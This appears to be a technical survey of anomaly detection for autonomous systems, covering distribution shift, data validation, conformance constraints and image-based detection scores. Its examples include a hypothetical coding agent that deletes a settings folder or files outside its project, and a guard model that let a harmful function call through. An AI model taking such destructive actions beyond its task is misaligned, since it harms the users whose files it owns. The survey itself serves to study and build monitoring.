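# Anomaly detection in the testing and live operation of autonomous AI systems

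## What an anomaly is and how it differs from a failure

Anomaly detection compares new data with a record of normal data and raises an alarm when the two do not match. Doctors use it to check scans, and factories use it to check machine parts. Developers of autonomous AI systems have a particular reason to use it, because these systems act with little or no human supervision. A driverless car, a robot or a software agent may mishandle a situation that nobody tested, with no person there to notice.

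A lane-keeping car and a coding agent will serve as examples of such systems. In the car, a camera films the road, a neural network estimates where the lane lines are, and a controller steers between them. The network learned what a lane line looks like from many example images, not from hand-written rules. The coding agent is a *language-model agent*, a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling software tools. Given a bug report, it opens files, edits them, runs the tests and stops. A *trace* is the time-ordered record of one such run, including its inputs, outputs, actions and errors.

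For either system, the developers need *reference data*, which are recorded examples that define what is normal for a given check, such as frames from past drives or traces of past coding runs. An *anomaly* is an input, internal state, output or course of action that does not fit the reference data or the rules for normal operation. A *failure* is a breach of the system's requirements, whether or not anything looked unusual. For example, the car fails if it leaves its lane, and the agent fails if it doesn't fix the bug or if it breaks something else.

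A *conformity check* is any test of whether new data fit the reference data or the rules. Most checks compute an *anomaly score*, a number that grows as an input or a run departs from the reference data. A crude example is the distance between a new frame and the most similar recorded frame. Developers choose a *threshold*, and a score above it triggers an alarm. A *monitor* is a component that runs beside the system, scores its data and raises these alarms.

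Bogdoll (2025), in *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, a doctoral thesis from Karlsruhe, collects competing definitions of anomaly, corner case, edge case and outlier, and finds that some concern the vehicle's surroundings and others the system inside it. He keeps both kinds, defining an external anomaly as something in the environment that is improbable given the training data, and an internal anomaly as something within the system that leads to wrong outputs. If a network cannot tell whether a pedestrian is standing or walking, even though its training data contain many pedestrians, the anomaly is only internal. If the network misses a pedestrian wearing a costume that is absent from the training data, there is both an external and an internal anomaly.

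The internal kind of anomaly includes an error by definition, so it can't be used to study how often anomalies and errors occur together. Robotics papers mostly use the narrower sense. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) defines anomalies as things that are *out-of-distribution* (OOD), meaning unlike the data the robot's model was trained on. They are worth flagging because they could indicate a failure, but they can also occur without one.

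### Four combinations

Since an anomaly and a failure are separate things, any run of a system falls into one of four groups.

| | Lane-keeping car | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous and failing | Fog thicker than in any recorded drive hides the lines, and the car drifts across one | A build tool returns an unfamiliar error, and the agent deletes a settings folder to get rid of it |
| Anomalous and harmless | A trailer with a tree on it passes in the next lane; the car holds its course | The agent takes three times the usual number of steps in a large project and fixes the bug |
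| Ordinary and failing | On a dry, sunny bend the network takes a tar seam for a lane line | The agent edits the right file in the usual way, the tests pass, and the fix is wrong for one value that no test covers |
| Ordinary and harmless | A routine motorway drive | A routine fix |

Anomaly detection can catch only the failures in the top row. Suppose that out of 10,000 runs, 40 are anomalous and fail, 360 are anomalous but harmless, 60 are ordinary but fail, and 9,540 are ordinary and harmless. Suppose also that the detector raises an alarm on every anomaly and on nothing else.

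Its *detection rate*, the share of real failures that an alarm precedes or accompanies, is 40 out of 100, or 40%. Its *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, is 360 out of 9,900, or 3.6%. Its *precision*, the share of alarms that correspond to a real failure, is 40 out of 400, or 10%. Better anomaly detection can't improve any of these figures, because the detection is already as good as it can be. The developers could lower the threshold until some ordinary runs also set off alarms, but if the failing runs among them score no higher than the rest, the detector would catch those failures only by chance and raise many needless alarms for each one caught.

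Researchers often summarize a detector's performance with a single number, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The flawless detector above scores about 0.68. But many papers on OOD detection report the AUROC for separating unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, and on that measure the same detector scores 1. Readers therefore need to know which two groups were compared to interpret a high AUROC.

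Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that very good out-of-distribution (OOD) detection results can give a false impression of safety. They think researchers should judge a monitor by whether it discards the model's wrong predictions, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same criterion and supports it by noting that classifiers often get some of their training examples wrong, even though those examples count as in-distribution. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection generally did worse at detecting failures, though this finding also supports the paper's case for its own failure detector.

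Bogdoll's thesis contains more direct evidence that many cases belong in the third row. He took two models trained for the same task by different methods, ran both on real driving data from laser scanners, and treated their disagreements as a sign that one of them was wrong. He found whole categories of model failure this way, most often in seemingly normal situations. The method misses mistakes that both models share, so it does not give the true proportions, but it does show that models can fail in familiar-looking scenes.

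Anomalies are still worth looking at because deep networks tend to do well on data like their training data and worse elsewhere. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives this as the rationale for OOD monitoring. Sometimes unfamiliarity is also the only sign that something is wrong. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) describes a guard model (a second model that screens a language model's behaviour) that had learned from its training set to treat all function calls as safe, and so let a harmful one through. On the paper's benchmark, a small guard model paired with an OOD detector outperformed a guard model twenty times larger working alone. The benchmark consists by design of failures unlike the guard's training data, so it covers the top row of the table but not the third.

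Judging a monitor by a different standard, as Guérin and colleagues propose, also gives it no new information. Researchers can count wrong predictions on a test set because someone has recorded the right answers. A monitor in a moving car doesn't have those answers, so it must use another signal in their place.

Anomaly detection can use more than one check, since "ordinary" always means ordinary to a particular check. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) considers a case in which an aircraft's camera image looks valid and the network's output is confident, but the network's internal state lacks the features its final stage relies on. A check on the internal state might detect this problem even though a check on the image would not. (The paper uses "out-of-model-scope" for these missing features, whereas Guérin and colleagues use it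 for wrong answers.) Developers can therefore move some failures from the third row to the first by adding a signal, but others will stay in the third row whatever signals they add.

### The operational design domain and its gaps

The developers of an autonomous system, such as a lane-keeping car, write down the conditions in which they intend it to work, including the heaviest rain or the strongest wind. These conditions are the system's *operational design domain* (ODD). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) starts from the ODD and places it within a set of nested regions. The outermost region, W, contains everything the system could meet in the world. Inside W is C, the ODD. Inside C is M, the part of the ODD that the trained model covers, and M contains pockets, labelled B, where the model has learned badly.

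Their example is a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the model may never learn it from only a handful of training images, so it falls in the gap between C and M. A third sign is in the data but falls in B, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score and the resulting model had not learned that sign.

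The three signs call for different checks. A rule can catch the Chinese sign if the ODD specifies which countries it covers. A comparison with the training images has a fair chance of catching the rare sign. The same comparison is nearly useless for the sign in B, because the training set contains similar images, so any warning has to come from the model's internal state or its outputs. Hodge and colleagues are somewhat inconsistent about region B. They take a broad view of OOD and class the region as out-of-distribution with respect to the model, yet elsewhere they describe it as in-distribution data that cause wrong inferences. The second description better matches what a distance to the training data would measure.

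Leaving these regions is not the same as failing, either. Hodge and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work, in which a ground robot avoids collisions using a neural network trained in buildings with white ceilings. Such networks often become highly uncertain in a building with black ceilings, although ceiling colour has no bearing on collisions. Hodge and colleagues also object that some authors use "in-distribution" to mean safe and "out-of-distribution" to mean unsafe. Outside the ODD, the system's safety is no longer assured, because the developers' argument for it assumed conditions that no longer hold.

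### When the data change

The anomalies so far have been single inputs or runs, but the statistics of the data can also change between training and use, or over time in use. This is called *distribution shift*, or drift. In the notation used here, x is an input, y is its correct label, p denotes probabilities in the training data, and q denotes probabilities in use. The joint probability of x and y can be factored as either p(x) p(y|x) or p(y) p(x|y), and *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies shifts by which factor differs between p and q.

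In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes from p(x) to q(x), but the relationship between inputs and labels, p(y|x), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The lane lines have not moved, so a perfect model would still find them, but a real model may miss them because it was trained on few images of dark roads.

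In *concept shift*, the inputs stay the same but the correct answer changes, so p(y|x) becomes q(y|x). *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of soft drink names, which differ across the United States. Concept shift is hard to detect because, if p(x) has not changed, any anomaly score computed from the inputs alone has the same distribution as before, and no threshold on it can reveal the change.

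*Label shift* is the reverse of covariate shift. The frequency of the labels changes from p(y) to q(y), while the distribution of inputs for each label, p(x|y), stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia detector that is trained on X-rays of which 0.1% show pneumonia and then, in January, finds it in 5% of patients. The disease looks the same but is more common, so a patient with a given symptom is more likely to have it. If a cough occurs in 80% of pneumonia patients and 5% of everyone else (made-up figures), a coughing patient has about a 1.6% chance of having pneumonia when the disease affects 0.1% of patients, and about a 46% chance when it affects 5%.

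Hodge and colleagues give the standard formula for label shift, but their example is a new class of object that was absent from the training data. Lipton and colleagues exclude that case, because their method can estimate the new label frequencies only if every label that occurs in use also has examples in training. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, treat the arrival of a new class as a separate problem, open set label shift, and note that the traditional corrections for label shift fail on it. Ordinary label shift is the special case in which no new class appears.

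When a familiar disease becomes more common, no single X-ray looks odd, so a monitor can detect the change only from a tally over many patients. A new disease may well produce images that look odd individually, though it may not if it resembles a known one. A team that took the review's illustration as the definition of label shift might install a check on single inputs and wrongly believe that it would detect label shift.

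### Why ordinary testing misses failures, and where the checks come in

Software testers traditionally list the situations a program should handle and try them, but for autonomous systems that list is endless. Bogdoll's examples from the road include a stop sign printed on a billboard and a vehicle under tow, which are rare for one driver but not for a whole fleet running the same software. Even 10,000 independent test runs have a 37% chance of missing a failure that occurs on average once in 10,000 runs, and the chance can be higher if the tests don't resemble real use.

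Another difficulty is that no correct answer is available in live operation. During testing, developers know where the lane lines are because someone marked them on the images, but nobody has marked the images a car records on the road. The coding agent's tests partly substitute for a correct answer, but they did not catch its failure in the third row of the table. Conformity checks are attractive here because they need only the reference data and the new data, both of which are available.

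Hodge and colleagues place such checks at each stage of a system's life. When developers write the specification, they should set a measurable requirement for the detector, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given true positive rate. These rates measure how well the detector recognises OOD data, so it can meet the requirement and still miss most failures. While developers assemble the training data, checks can reveal mislabelled examples and parts of the ODD that the data do not cover. During training and verification, the same kind of check shows where the model is weak or overconfident, and the results can inform the decision to release.

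After release, monitors check for single odd inputs, slow or sudden shifts across many inputs, and entirely new situations. An alarm may alert a human operator or switch the system to a safer, reduced mode. If the shift lasts, the developers revisit the specification, revise the ODD and retrain both the model and the detector. The review describes techniques without ranking them. It reports that very few papers give running times and even fewer give the worst case, which is the relevant figure for a moving vehicle.

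*Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) examines what experts could verify about AI systems that governments buy. It finds that monitoring is relatively easy to set up once somebody has chosen the quantity to watch, but that choosing the quantity is harder. The paper points out that every method of anomaly detection needs some specification of which behaviour counts as a change, and that an unintended consequence outside that specification may raise no alarm.

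## Defining normal: signals, reference data and rules

A monitor's developers must first choose which signals to record. They can record them at several points between the sensor and the finished job, and their choice limits which faults the monitor can detect.

| Signal | A fault it can reveal | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | Mud covers part of the car's camera | The image is clear, but the network takes a tar seam for a lane line |
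| Internal activations (the numbers inside the network as it works) | A new road surface produces activations unlike those from any training image | The tar seam produces the same activations as a painted line |
| Outputs | The estimated lane width jumps from 3.5 to 6 metres between two frames | The estimate drifts smoothly and plausibly towards the seam |
| Actions | The coding agent deletes files outside its project | The agent edits the right file in the usual way, and the fix is wrong |
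| System-level counts, such as handovers to a driver or retries by an agent | Drivers take over twice as often on one road after a change to its markings | One severe error among thousands of normal drives |

A monitor on the inputs can raise an alarm soonest, before the model produces anything, but it cannot show what the model will do with them. Activations and outputs provide some of that information. Counts are the slowest signal, since establishing that handovers have doubled takes many drives. However, they can reveal a concept shift that input scores miss, because drivers will keep correcting the car.

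*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 studies and sorted what people monitor into four categories: data, model behaviour, operations and infrastructure, and responsible use, which includes fairness to different groups. Accuracy and drift get far more attention than responsible use and have more mature tools. Many teams track changes in data and predictions as a proxy for accuracy.

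### Hand-written checks

The simplest definition of normal is a list of rules written by an engineer, often called a *schema*. It gives each data field's type, allowed range and unit, and whether the field may be empty. Some rules relate one field to another. For example, an agent's run cannot end before it starts, and a car's wheel speed should roughly match its speed by satellite positioning. These checks need no training, and an alarm from one identifies the problem directly. They also address common faults. Naveed and colleagues list wrong formats, missing values and corrupted data among the causes of bad predictions in live systems.

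Type and range checks can miss unit errors. Hodge and colleagues mention a software module that calculates the outside temperature in Celsius while the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. If it is 20 °C outside, the module sends the number 20 and the system reads it as 20 °F, or about −7 °C, so a car might prepare for ice on a mild day. The value passes a type check because it is a number. If the engineers allow −40 to 120 °F, it also passes a range check, as would any Celsius reading from −40 to 50.

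A rule that compares two fields works better. If the car has a second thermometer that reports in Fahrenheit, it reads 68 when the first reads 20, and the gap of 48 breaks a rule that allows a difference of at most 10. When the true temperature is C degrees Celsius, the gap is 0.8C + 32, so this rule detects the mix-up on any day warmer than −27.5 °C. A range check has some value for the opposite mix-up, where a system set up for Celsius receives Fahrenheit readings. If the system allows at most 50, it will reject these readings whenever the weather is warmer than 10 °C, so it would probably find the fault in summer but could miss it all winter. Sending the unit with the number would remove the need to infer it.

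Large companies have run checks like these for years. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck et al., 2019) describes Google's system, which hundreds of product teams were then using on several petabytes of data a day. One difficulty it discusses is that machine-learning software tends to keep running when its input is odd, whereas an ordinary program might crash and so alert somebody.

Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, report less success at Meta. The company's existing schema checks did not precisely catch its models' failures, and they call schema validation "necessary but not sufficient". Engineers had also set an alert for any field whose share of non-empty values fell by more than 30%. It raised so many false alarms that they silenced it. Some engineers improved its precision by tuning the threshold by hand, but this took a lot of work and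 they eventually gave up the method.

A dataset at Meta can have tens of thousands of fields, and a few of them are nearly always broken, often without affecting the model. Many fields also move together, such as those recording whether a user watched a video for one second, two seconds or five, so a single fault can set off many alerts. Shankar and colleagues therefore grouped correlated fields and raised alarms on the groups. They tested this on about a month of data from each of two Instagram systems. On average, precision was 2.1 times that of an earlier method, with a much larger gain on the system that failed less often. They counted a day as bad if the model's error rose, its probabilities became badly calibrated or users' clicks fell sharply, so the comparison reflects real drops in performance, not just unusual data.

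Writing rules for thousands of fields takes a long time, so software libraries such as Amazon's Deequ and Google's TensorFlow Data Validation can suggest rules from a sample of the data. According to *Automated Data Quality Validation in an End-to-End GNN Framework* (2025), the suggested rules catch simple range errors, such as an impossible age, but miss errors in the relations between fields.

*PrismaDV* (2026), by Chen, Phani and Schelter, uses an invented travel company to show how suggested rules can be both too loose and too strict. On the first night, a batch of bookings passes every rule that Deequ suggested, but the program that emails discounts to customers crashes because it requires an email address for every completed booking and one is missing. On the second night, the rules reject a batch because it contains the location "GER" and the guest category 3. Both values are rare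 but valid, so the engineers release the batch. A different program then crashes because it divides revenue by the standard deviation of revenue, which is zero that night.

Chen and colleagues propose having a language model read the code that uses the data, work out what the code assumes and write rules to match. They report a gain of more than 26 points in F1, a combined measure of precision and detection rate, on a benchmark of 60 tasks that they built themselves. The benchmark covers tables of business data, where the code states many of its assumptions. A neural network's assumptions are in its weights, and nobody can read them in the same way. The response to a failed check also depends on the setting. In *Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026), a follow-up paper, the system quarantines the batch and alerts an engineer, but a car on a motorway can't set aside the next camera frame and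 wait for an engineer.

### Learned rules: conformance constraints

*Conformance Constraint Discovery* (Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) describes how to learn relations between numerical fields from their values alone, without using the code or the model. A *conformance constraint* requires a weighted sum of the fields to stay within bounds. The fields can be weighted in endless ways, and the paper's main result is that the useful sums are those that barely vary across the reference data.

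The running example is a table of flights with departure time (DT) and arrival time (AT), both in minutes after midnight, and duration (DUR) in minutes. One flight leaves at 14:30, lands at 18:20 and lasts 230 minutes, so AT − DT − DUR = 1100 − 870 − 230 = 0. For three other daytime flights the result is −5, 5 and −2, because the records contain small errors. Since AT − DT − DUR varies by only a few minutes, its bounds can be tight. Arrival time alone varies by hours, so bounds wide enough to contain it would accept almost any value.

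To set the bounds, Fariha and colleagues take the mean of the combination plus or minus four standard deviations. They avoid the minimum and maximum because one odd row could move either a long way. For the four flights the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 3.6, which gives bounds of about −15 and 14. The violation is zero inside the bounds. Outside them it is

violation = 1 − e^(−d/σ),

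where d is the distance to the nearest bound and σ is the standard deviation. If a flight's recorded times and duration disagree by 20 minutes, d is about 6 and the violation is about 0.8. An overnight flight that leaves at 22:30, lands at 06:10 and lasts 458 minutes gives 370 − 1350 − 458 = −1438, because the table has no arrival date, and its violation is practically 1. A ten-hour daytime flight whose times agree scores 0, even if every flight in the reference data was short. A check on how common each duration is would flag it.

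To find the combinations, the method uses a variant of principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions in which data vary most and least. Analysts normally keep the high-variance directions and throw the rest away. Fariha and colleagues keep them all and give the low-variance ones more weight. In outline, the program works as follows:

1. It drops the columns that are not numerical and adds a column of ones, which absorbs constant offsets.
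2. It multiplies the transpose of this table by the table itself and computes the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. Each eigenvector, without its entry for the column of ones, supplies the weights for one combination.
3. It sets bounds for each combination and gives the rule an importance of 1/log(2 + σ), rescaled so that the importances add up to 1.
4. It scores a new row by adding up the violations, each multiplied by its importance.

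This takes a few seconds even for six million rows, though the rules can be hard to read. On the full airline data the program found 0.7 AT − 0.7 DT − 0.14 DUR − 0.07 DIS ≈ 0, where DIS is the distance in miles. The rule combines the relation above with a second one, that a flight takes about 0.12 minutes per mile. An engineer who got an alarm from this rule would not easily know which field to check.

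A model could make a wrong prediction when data breaks such a rule. If AT equals DT + DUR for every training flight, the model may learn to use either the arrival time or departure plus duration, because both give the same predictions on the training data. For an overnight flight the two quantities differ by 1,440 minutes, and if the two versions of the model then make different predictions, at least one is wrong. Fariha and colleagues call a row *unsafe* when two functions that the model could have learned both fit all the training data but disagree on that row. They prove that some constraint flags exactly the unsafe rows, but the proof assumes noise-free data and an ideal constraint, and they concede that their method may not find the best one.

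They tested the idea on data from 2008 flights. They trained a linear regression model on daytime flights only to predict arrival delay, and learned the constraints from the same flights without the delay column.

| Flights | Average violation | Mean absolute error of predicted delay |
|---|---|---|
| Training set (daytime) | 0.02% | 18.95 |
| New daytime flights | 0.02% | 18.89 |
| New overnight flights | 27.68% | 80.54 |
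| Mixture of the two | 8.87% | 38.60 |

Violation and error rise together, but the table provides less evidence than four independent rows would. Both figures for the mixture match a blend of the two rows above it with about 32% overnight flights, so the table effectively compares two groups. Fariha and colleagues also sampled 1,000 flights from the mixture and sorted them by violation. Every flight with a high violation had a large prediction error, so they report no false positives, but a few flights with a low violation also had a large error. The result is encouraging, though they built the test around a condition they knew was missing from the training data, and most of the alarms were presumably overnight flights.

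They describe the method's errors more cautiously than this result would suggest. False positives arise when the data break a constraint that the model does not rely on. For example, a mismatch in the times of night flights would not make a model less accurate if it predicted delay from the airline and the month alone. They accept some of these false alarms, partly because the correct answer may later come to depend on a column that the model now ignores. False negatives arise when the important relation is not linear, as with two fields whose product stays constant. The method could also miss a badly wrong prediction when a storm delays an ordinary daytime flight, because the flight's data would break no rule about times and distances.

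### Choosing the reference data

Nothing was wrong with the overnight flights. They broke the rule because the reference data included none, and the alarms were useful because the model had not been trained on any either. If the developers had trained the model on overnight flights but left them out of the monitor's reference data, every one would have set off a needless alarm. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the monitor's reference data include a condition that the model never learned, the monitor raises no alarm when the model gets it wrong. When an alarm is meant to show that the model has not learned a condition, the reference data should therefore cover the same conditions as the model's training data.

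However, pooling the rare condition with the rest of the reference data can make the rule too loose. Suppose that AT − DT − DUR has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4 for daytime flights, so the bounds are −16 and 16. Overnight flights have values near −1,440. If they make up 1% of the reference data, the standard deviation rises to about 143 and the bounds widen to roughly −590 and 560, so a daytime flight whose duration is wrong by five hours now passes. Above about 6%, the overnight flights themselves score zero. Faulty records widen the bounds in the same way, which is how a fault already in the reference data becomes part of "normal".

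Learning separate rules for separate conditions avoids much of this. Fariha and colleagues split the data by any column with at most 50 distinct values, such as the month or the airline, and learn a set of constraints for each part. Their flight table has no column that marks overnight flights, so somebody would have to notice the difference and add one. A value that never occurs in the reference data gets the maximum violation score, so every flight by a new airline would score 1, however ordinary its times. *Non-Invasive Fairness in Learning through the Lens of Data Drift* (2023) applies the same idea to people, with separate constraints for the majority and minority groups in a dataset, because bounds fitted to everyone at once would mostly describe the majority.

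The reference period also matters. User behaviour at Meta differs between weekdays, weekends and big shopping days. Shankar and colleagues found that many methods compare today's data with yesterday's, or with one average of the past, and so raise alarms every weekend. Their system compares a Monday, for example, with each of several earlier days, including weekends. In its first week of use, the alarms seemed almost random because there was too little history for comparison. Their two test sets covered only June to August, so the results don't cover Christmas.

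What is normal also depends on where a system works and what job it does. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for American roads and imported into Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layout differ. Even within one hospital, a cleaning robot and a delivery robot encounter different data, so data recorded by one is a poor reference for the other.

The amount of data needed depends mostly on the rarest condition the reference has to cover. If icy bridges occur in one drive out of 1,000, developers need about 3,000 drives for a 95% chance of recording at least one. They can't estimate a standard deviation from a single example, and they would need 30,000 drives to expect 30 examples. They would need fewer drives if they deliberately collected data in winter. The reference data will also need updating after release, as conditions change.

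Faults in reference data are hard to detect using that data alone. Shankar and colleagues describe how a logging bug at Meta can corrupt a whole day of data, including the part set aside for testing. A model retrained on that day's data passes its test, because the test data contain the same fault, and then performs badly in use. Models are often retrained every few hours, faster than engineers can fix the bug. When their system searches for similar past days, it excludes those known to be bad, but somebody has to identify them first. The program by Chen and colleagues discards any proposed rule that the sample data violate. This is sensible if the sample is clean, but if it already contains a fault, the program discards the rule that would have caught it.

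Fariha and colleagues tested the effect of adding what they call noise to their reference data. Using readings from motion sensors worn by 15 people, they trained a classifier to tell the people apart from data on sitting, standing and lying, then tested it on walking and running. As they mixed more walking and running into the training data, violations on the test data fell and the classifier's accuracy improved, so violation and loss of accuracy stayed correlated, at 0.82. However, the added rows were real examples of the test condition, and the classifier learned from them too. The experiment therefore shows what happens when coverage improves, but not what happens when the reference data contain broken readings that teach the model nothing useful.

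Many detectors learn from labelled examples, so wrong labels are a separate problem. Hodge and colleagues report a study by Humblot-Renaux and others, who trained 20 out-of-distribution detection methods with unreliable labels. Overall, performance clearly fell, by amounts that were hard to predict. Many methods could not distinguish familiar inputs that the model had misclassified from unfamiliar ones.

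### Built-in and separate detectors

Once developers have the signals and the reference data, they must decide whether the detector will be part of the model or separate from it. Hodge and colleagues call the two designs filters and wrappers.

The usual example of a built-in detector is a classifier's own confidence. The network already computes a probability for each class, so the monitor needs almost no extra computation to raise an alarm when the highest one is low. But the detector is tied to the model, so a network that confidently mistakes a tar seam for a lane line won't trigger an alarm, and retraining the network also changes the detector. Fariha and colleagues add that these confidence values are often badly calibrated, and that regression models, like the one that predicts flight delays, don't provide a comparable measure.

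A separate detector might measure the distance between a new input and the training data, or apply conformance constraints. Developers can design it for the task, and Hodge and colleagues note that it can even target familiar inputs that the model has learned badly. However, it takes extra computing, and many separate detectors work only with the model they were built around. The detector is also less independent if developers fit it to the same recordings that trained the model, because both will then treat a fault in those recordings as normal.

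Of these methods, conformance constraints need the least access to the model, since they use neither its internals nor its predictions. Fariha and colleagues chose this design so that the check can raise an alarm before the model makes a prediction, and so that an auditor without access to the model can run it. The design also causes the false positives they describe, because a detector without access to the model can't identify which relations the model doesn't use.

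## Scoring a single input or a single run

Conformance constraints give an anomaly score for a row of numerical fields. But a camera frame can contain more than 100,000 pixel values, and a pixel means little by itself. Detectors for images therefore mostly use one of four scores: the model's confidence, the distance to the training examples, an estimate of how probable the input is, or the error in rebuilding the input from a compressed copy.

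### Confidence

A classifier computes a number for each class, known as a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If f_c(x) is the logit of class c for input x, the simplest measure of confidence is the highest probability:

confidence = max_c e^(f_c(x)) / Σ_k e^(f_k(x))

An input with low confidence gets a high anomaly score. The *energy score* also depends on the size of the logits:

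E(x) = −T log Σ_c e^(f_c(x)/T)

T is a setting called the temperature, which *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) sets to 1. Familiar inputs should have lower energy. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier gives one image the logits 6, 2 and 1, and another the logits 3, −1 and −2. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the confidence is 0.98 for both images. The energies are −6.0 and −3.0, so only the energy score ranks the second image as more unusual.

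The energy score takes as little compute as softmax confidence, and neither is always better. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025), the energy score missed the fewest unfamiliar images on the MobileNetV3 network, while the largest logit alone did best on the Swin Transformer. Developers would have to compare the scores on their own model.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured two ways that confidence scores fail. One is that a network can be unsure about a familiar input because the input is ambiguous. Many photos in ImageNet, a large image collection, show objects from several classes, and networks trained on it are unsure about them. When Li and colleagues tried to separate these photos from images of unknown classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

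A model can also be confident about unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, then counted the unfamiliar images that also passed. Averaged over 14 networks, more than 60% did, whichever confidence score they used. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another let through more than 92% of the examples from one unfamiliar dataset and more than 95% from another, SNLI. A random score would let through 95%. However, SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have answered many of those examples correctly, making an alarm unnecessary for them.

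### Distance to the training examples

Just before computing the logits, a network condenses the image into a list of numbers h(x), called its *features*. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from h(x) to the features of the k-th closest training example. The *Mahalanobis distance* replaces the individual examples with the mean μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features vary around their class means.

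d²(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The inverse matrix scales each direction by its usual spread. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, an input 2 units from the mean on only the first feature scores 2²/2² = 1, while an input 2 units from the mean on only the second scores 2²/0.5² = 16.

In operation, the nearest-neighbour score needs the whole training set, while the Mahalanobis score needs only the class means and one matrix. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, timed a nearest-neighbour search over 8,160 training images at about 2 seconds per frame, for a camera that delivered a frame every 50 milliseconds. Their search compared raw pixels; searching the much shorter lists of features would be faster.

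Both scores work less well when there are many features. According to *CORE* (2026), the Mahalanobis score suffers from "covariance collapse" and the nearest-neighbour score suffers from *hubness*. Hubness means that a few training examples become the nearest neighbours of many inputs, so unfamiliar inputs look close to the training data.

A larger problem is that the network may never have learned the features that would reveal the anomaly. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell apart aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

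Even when the useful features exist, the many irrelevant ones make the distance less informative. Li and colleagues used examples of the unfamiliar data to pick the most useful directions, which raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so developers can't choose them without knowing what unfamiliar data the system will encounter. Confidence and distance scores do well on benchmarks with varied photos but worse when the training data come from a single domain, such as medical scans or factory inspection, according to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), which proposes its own remedy.

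### Estimated density

A generative model can estimate an image's probability density p(x) without using classes. The anomaly score is −log p(x), so an improbable image scores high. Researchers often divide this score by the number of pixel values and report the result in *bits per dimension*. This method requires training a second model and running it on every frame.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that a density model can rate unfamiliar inputs as more probable than familiar ones. They trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photos of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 photos averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where fewer bits mean higher density. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap amounts to about 3,300 bits, or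 a density roughly 2^3300 times as high for the house numbers. Two other types of generative model gave the same result. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not rate CIFAR-10 photos as more probable.

Nalisnick and colleagues analysed a simplified version of the model and traced the result partly to the variance of the data. A bell curve in many dimensions shows how this can happen. The density is highest at the centre, but almost no samples fall near it because the region around it has so little volume. With 3,072 independent dimensions, the density at the centre is about e^1536 times the density at a typical sample. A flat grey image at the centre would therefore get the best possible score, although nothing like it occurs in the data.

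A better density model doesn't necessarily help. In an example from Li and colleagues, each input is a single number. Familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The exact model of the familiar data gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because it scores −2 and 2 as equally odd. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, gives about 0.92, because it scores larger numbers as odder. In general, the probability that x is unfamiliar depends on p(x | unfamiliar)/p(x), and a model of normal data supplies only the denominator. In the same paper, the Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, also failed to detect unfamiliar data.

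### Reconstruction error

An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from the code. Developers train it on normal data and expect it to do worse on anything else. The score is the average squared difference between the n values of the input x and those of the rebuilt version x̂:

error = (1/n) Σ_j (x_j − x̂_j)²

It costs one pass through the autoencoder and needs neither labels nor access to the monitored model.

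Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that an input can be arbitrarily far from all the training data and still have a reconstruction error of zero. For example, suppose the normal data are pairs of equal numbers between 1 and 10, such as (3, 3) or (7, 7). A simple autoencoder that compresses each pair to one number learns to replace any input with the nearest pair of equal numbers. It rebuilds (3, 1) as (2, 2), for an error of 1, but it rebuilds (1000, 1000) perfectly. Conformance constraints have the same weakness.

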